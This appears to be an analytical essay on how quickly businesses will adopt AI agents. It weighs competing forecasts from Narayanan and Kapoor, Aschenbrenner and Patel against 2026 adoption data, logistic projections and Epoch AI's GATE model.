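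In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with dial-up internet. In the 1990s, many people waited years for a PC they could afford, and meanwhile learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house. A chatbot reaches everyone on the day of its release, so people must decide at once whether to use it, which makes adoption feel very fast. They think removing the wait "probably made diffusion slightly faster", but learning and reorganising still take time.

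They also point out that access doesn't reliably predict use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5, released in August 2025, started switching to the thinking model automatically. In that case the supplier increased use without waiting for users to learn when to choose a thinking model.

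The economist Tyler Cowen also expects AI to spread slowly, though faster than electricity, which arguably took up to forty years. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that the least efficient sectors make up a growing share of the economy and will be slow to use AI well. Even if AI found ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would still have to wait for the regulator to approve the drugs.

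Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected better agents to shorten the fourth stage as well. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), he compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes into the job, who hasn't read the company's documents or met the team but will be useful a month later. He expected that by 2027 AI would learn a firm's background in a similar way, work on one project for weeks and operate a computer as a person does. A firm could then take on this "drop-in remote worker" much as it takes on staff.

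Weaker agents take a lot of tedious work to fit into a firm. Aschenbrenner thought many firms would still be doing that work when the drop-in worker arrived and made it unnecessary, so the economic value of AI might jump suddenly. He conceded that regulation or social choices could slow the change in fields such as medicine and law. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that competition could instead speed up adoption, because nimble start-ups or lightly regulated countries might adopt first and outcompete everyone else.

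The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a truly human-like AI would spread quickly. He concludes from the slow uptake that no such AI exists yet, and calls it "cope" to blame slow diffusion instead. He points out that companies hire people all the time, and that skilled immigrants find a place in an economy without decades of reorganisation. He argues that an AI worker should be easier to take on than a person, since it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had tested one copy could add another without the risk of a bad hire.

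Patel thinks AI still lacks the ability to learn on the job. An AI researcher once told a biologist that it would be easy to train a model to recognise macrophages, a kind of immune cell, on her slides. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and most jobs need many small skills like this. People pick these skills up as they work, but nobody will train a model separately for each one. Patel expected it to take another five to ten years before AI could learn on the job as well as people do.

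The comparison with hiring leaves out the employment contracts, references and insurance that developed around human workers. Because of these, a firm that hires a bookkeeper knows roughly who is liable if the bookkeeper steals. With an agent, the firm has to work much of this out for itself. Firms could therefore be slow to adopt agents even if the agents were as capable as human bookkeepers.

All three positions are about complementary investment, which still delays adoption when the software is sold by subscription. A strong agent could merge our plumbing-parts wholesaler's duplicate suppliers and perhaps work out the clerk's unwritten rule from years of approved invoices. It couldn't give itself permission to release payments or decide what the three clerks will do next. Aschenbrenner's argument is most convincing for work like merging suppliers and inferring rules, while Narayanan and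 Kapoor's is most convincing for decisions about permissions and staff roles. Patel doubts that agents can yet do the first kind of work reliably.

### What 2026 can tell us

AI's abilities improved much faster in 2026 than the share of firms using it grew. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. This was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a 40-hour working week in about two more months.

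The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. Over roughly the same period, the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18% to about a quarter.

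This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that the effects would be gradual even if capabilities advanced rapidly. They also wrote that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt that prediction. The effect on jobs also looks small so far. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports two rounds of a Census question on whether AI had changed a business's total employment in the past six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% said AI had raised it and 2.6% said AI had lowered it. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%.

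But the share of firms using AI doesn't measure how much each firm uses it, which is what better agents should mainly increase. Use within firms did respond more, rising fourfold among existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers.

Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that the drop-in worker he forecast for 2027 hasn't arrived yet. An agent that fails almost three in five freelance projects still needs someone to check everything it does. But if agents come to succeed at nine in ten projects and firms still take years to hand over work, he will have been wrong about integration.

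The year's results are a problem for Patel's view, because a sixteenfold improvement on paid freelance work should have had a visible effect if AI had lacked only ability. He could answer that freelance projects come with a written brief and the necessary files, so they require little of the on-the-job learning he thinks AI lacks. A high score on the index therefore wouldn't show that AI can learn on the job.

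Software development, where firms use AI most heavily, seems to support both sides, because programming is among the things models do best and firms need relatively little reorganisation to use AI for it.

Comparing young and old firms is more informative, because both can rent the same models but young firms have fewer old routines to change. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms, which suggests that integration slows adoption at older ones. The evidence isn't strong, since young firms also do different kinds of work.

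Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) doubt that adoption figures will settle the dispute. Their review for the American research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treats the speed of diffusion as one of three questions that divide forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

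According to Sarma and colleagues, fast sign-ups support forecasts of rapid spread, but the lack of an effect on national statistics supports neither side, because it fits both slow integration and the early years of a technology that later proves transformative. Users' own reports don't settle the matter either. In one trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Sarma and colleagues think an answer may have to wait until far more capable systems meet real obstacles in firms.

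They also report a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it put the full automation of labour at 2116. The 69-year gap probably comes from researchers answering two differently worded questions inconsistently, because the review finds that wording alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years. If the gap were a forecast of diffusion, AI would take longer to spread after its invention than the average technology of the past two centuries took to reach a country.

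### How many firms will use AI

The logistic formula needs start and end figures that measure the same thing. The Census Bureau's old question gave 3.7% in September 2023, as Tabarrok notes, and its broader question gave 24.6% three years later. Using these two figures would give a *b* of about 0.7 and a climb from 10% to 90% in six years, but much of that speed would come from the change in wording.

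On the new question alone, the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under a year, which gives a *b* of about 0.50, roughly three times the value for cloud services in European firms. With a ceiling of 100%, the nine-year climb runs from mid-2024 to spring 2033.

Two points less than a year apart are a weak basis for this. If each figure could be off by one percentage point, *b* could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.65, and the climb could take 7 to 12 years. A value of 0.4 to 0.5 is a reasonable central guess. The ceiling is a bigger problem, because a curve with any ceiling above 24.6% can pass exactly through both points:

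| Ceiling | *b* | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Share of firms, end of 2027 | Share of firms, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 9 | 38% | 74% |
| 75% | 0.55 | 8 | 37% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 6 | 35% | 47% |
| 35% | 1.00 | 4 | 31% | 35% |

Adoption appears to be moving faster now if the ceiling is lower, so a high *b* can mean that growth will soon stop. Another year of data won't show which of the top three rows is right, because they differ by only three points at the end of 2027. The last row is probably too low, since Willison's chart shows that about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees and 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 already use AI. But most American firms are much smaller, and many may never have a use for it.

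The comparison with cloud services also mixes two populations. Eurostat surveys firms with at least ten employees, while the Census figure includes firms with as few as one. The Census question covers any kind of AI, so it counts firms that only use a chatbot to write adverts, and the table therefore gives an upper limit for the use of agents.

### How much of their work agents will do

In health care, AI use is spreading across businesses faster than it is deepening within them. The share of American health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026, faster than the average for all businesses, according to Kent Applied. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that diagnostic systems that match doctors in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training.

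Most doctors can be counted as AI users even if few use it for diagnosis, because a clinic that uses AI only to transcribe notes counts as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, including for transcription. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024.

Depth therefore needs its own forecast. Suppose agents now do 3% of the work in a typical firm that uses AI. The median firm among Ramp's paying customers spends $16 a month per employee, which would buy roughly that much work at the $3.40 an hour of the earlier example. The 3% is probably too high, since much of that money pays for seats that people use lightly.

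The table shows three speeds at which depth might grow from the end of 2026. The slowest is that of cloud adoption in Europe, and the middle one is that of AI's current spread across firms. The fastest matches the fourfold growth in nine months among existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers (ln 4 / 0.75 ≈ 1.85). Breadth follows the curve with a ceiling of 100%, so it is 50% at the end of 2028 and 74% at the end of 2030. The last two columns multiply breadth by depth, treating all firms as the same size.

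| *b* for depth | Depth in firms using AI, end of 2028 | Share of all firms' work, end of 2028 | Share of all firms' work, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.50 | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| 1.85 | 56% | 28% | 72% |

The forecast depends much more on how fast depth grows than on the ceiling on breadth. Cutting that ceiling from 100% to 50% lowers the middle figure for 2028 from about 4% to about 3%, while changing the speed of depth gives figures from 2% to 28%. The fastest row is also the least reliable, because it treats each extra token as extra work and because a few firms' early growth seldom lasts for years.

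Executives' expectations are close to the slower rows. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%. If handing an hour of work to an agent saves half an hour after someone has checked the result, a 1.4% productivity gain requires handing over about 2.8% of the work. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

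### How well firms have predicted their own use

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares these answers with the share of businesses that reported using AI six months later. Adoption at first fell short of expectations, then briefly exceeded them, and has recently been close to them.

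Businesses' forecasts of AI use have become more accurate, according to figures reported by TechInformed. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Businesses in finance and professional services still underestimated growth in their use of AI.

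BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' predictions were on average within 2 percentage points of actual use, although accuracy varied widely across industries. But under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose by about 2 points in six months, so a forecast of no change might have been about as accurate. The late-2025 forecast is more impressive because firms predicted most of a rise of three or four points.

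Six months is also a short time to predict, and many firms that expect to use AI by then already use it or have chosen a product. The executives' three-year forecasts have no comparable track record. Many British firms started using AI without a plan, which is another reason to be cautious about those forecasts.

Highfill and Samuels also checked whether firms got what they wanted from AI by comparing the reasons early adopters gave for using it between 2016 and 2018 with later changes in each industry. Industries where more firms wanted to expand their range of products later had faster productivity growth. Where more firms wanted to automate tasks, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. These are coarse industry averages from before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about today's agents. But they suggest that a firm's stated aim to automate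 is a poor guide to how much work it will hand over to AI.

### How many years renting can save

The breadth forecast has AI spreading from 10% to 90% of firms in nine years. Renting and retrofitting can explain only part of that speed. Suppose an earlier technology took 30 years to spread as far, including 8 years spent finding money for equipment and waiting for old machines to wear out. Avoiding those delays would account for 8 of the 21 years by which AI is faster. Something else would have to explain the other 13, such as a more useful product or one that is easier to start using.

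Removing the wait saves even less time if waiting and learning overlap. If firms spent 5 of the 8 years learning while they waited, removing the wait saves only 3 years and leaves 27. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this overlap in the case of dial-up internet.

There is another problem with subtracting years from a curve. If every firm needed the same 8 years to get its equipment, every firm would now adopt 8 years sooner. The whole curve would start earlier and then climb just as slowly as before. The climb itself gets shorter only if some firms had been waiting longer than others. It falls to 22 years if the firms that were slowest to buy were also slowest at everything else. If the two delays were unrelated, it falls only to about 29:

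√(30² − 8²) ≈ 28.9

The square root appears because unrelated delays partly cancel out, as a firm that is slow to buy may be quick to reorganise. The calculation assumes the delays are roughly bell-shaped, which real ones may not be, but it suggests that the main effect of renting should be a quick start. ChatGPT's growth fits that pattern. It reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that a year later the number had apparently only doubled.

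Cloud services spread slowly even though firms rented them from the start, so subscription pricing doesn't guarantee fast adoption. If AI agents need as much work on data and old systems as accounting software did, paying for them monthly won't make them spread any faster than accounting software did.

Agents might shorten that work themselves. The three positions can be put in terms of how the remaining 22 years divide between tasks that an agent could do, such as cleaning data and connecting programs, and things that people have to agree among themselves, such as permissions, liability and new jobs for staff. If agents did their tasks ten times as fast, the climb would still take 18.4 years (18 + 4/10) if 18 of the 22 years went on reaching agreement, but 4.9 years (3 + 19/10) if only 3 did.

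Narayanan and Kapoor's view is closer to the first case and Aschenbrenner's to the second. Patel would accept something like the second, but would start counting the years only when AI can learn on the job. Nobody has measured how the years divide between the two parts. The wholesaler's list of tasks suggests that both are substantial, and the second probably grows as the work becomes more important, because more people have to approve it.

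### What suppliers could serve

Suppliers would also need enough capacity to meet the forecasts. In the depth example, 27% of firms now use agents for 3% of their work, so agents do about 0.8% of all firms' work. In the fastest row, they do about 35 times as much by the end of 2028.

In the slower of the previous section's two capacity estimates, capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 6-fold in two years and 39-fold in four. That would cap agents at about 5% of the work at the end of 2028 and 32% at the end of 2030. The two slower forecasts stay below this cap, so capacity would hold back only the fastest. If the energy needed for a given task instead keeps falling tenfold a year, the cap is far above all three forecasts.

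The cap would be tighter for ordinary firms if the heaviest users also keep growing, because those users can usually outbid a wholesaler for scarce chips.

### A model without slow users

Epoch AI has built a formal model that links AI's progress to the whole economy. *GATE* (2025) starts with effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The more of it developers have, the larger the share of tasks that AI can do. In simplified form:

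share of tasks AI can do = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (1 − *m*/*Δ*)

Here *f*₀ is the share of tasks AI can do at the start, *Δ* is the number of tenfold increases in compute needed to raise that share from *f*₀ to 100%, and *m* is how many of those increases remain. If *f*₀ is 10%, *Δ* is 4 and *m* is 2, AI can do 55% of tasks. A smaller *Δ* makes automation more abrupt.

In the GATE model, an imaginary planner makes every decision for the world economy. Once AI can do a task and automating it is worthwhile, the planner automates it immediately. The modeled economy has no firms with budgets, auditors or duplicate supplier lists. GATE does include friction on the supply side, because expanding the stock of chips or other capital quickly costs more than expanding it slowly. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how much compute automation will need, which tends to delay investment.

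Human work still limits growth in the model because tasks complement each other, so the ones AI can't yet do hold back total output, much like the drug regulator in Cowen's example. Users can choose between two extremes, in which displaced workers either move to the remaining tasks at once or never work again.

In its announcement, Epoch AI reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output and that automation could raise economic growth to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year. Even under cautious assumptions, the world could within two decades have enough compute to automate most tasks. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* drew attention to the default scenario, which projected 23% growth in world output in 2027.

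In its guide to the model, Epoch AI presents these figures as conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, and treats them as much less reliable than the general pattern. According to the announcement, the assumption that AI without a body can replace people in every task also pushes the results up. The blog post *On not feeling the AGI* objects that a model without regulatory, legal and social friction misses the questions that matter most if AI doesn't take off suddenly. The GATE paper acknowledges this gap and names rules that could restrict the automation of lawyers and judges as a possible addition to the model.

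In GATE, building capacity takes time and money, but users have no upfront costs, old equipment or reorganisation to deal with. The model therefore can't show how much subscriptions speed up diffusion, because it leaves out both the obstacles that subscriptions remove and those that they don't. It is more useful as a guide to how fast AI could spread if users caused no delay.

With its default settings, the model immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into developing AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together plan capital spending for 2026 of less than 4% of that amount. Investors may not share the model's assumption that AI will eventually do every task, and they have to wait for customers to change how they work, a delay the model's planner doesn't face.
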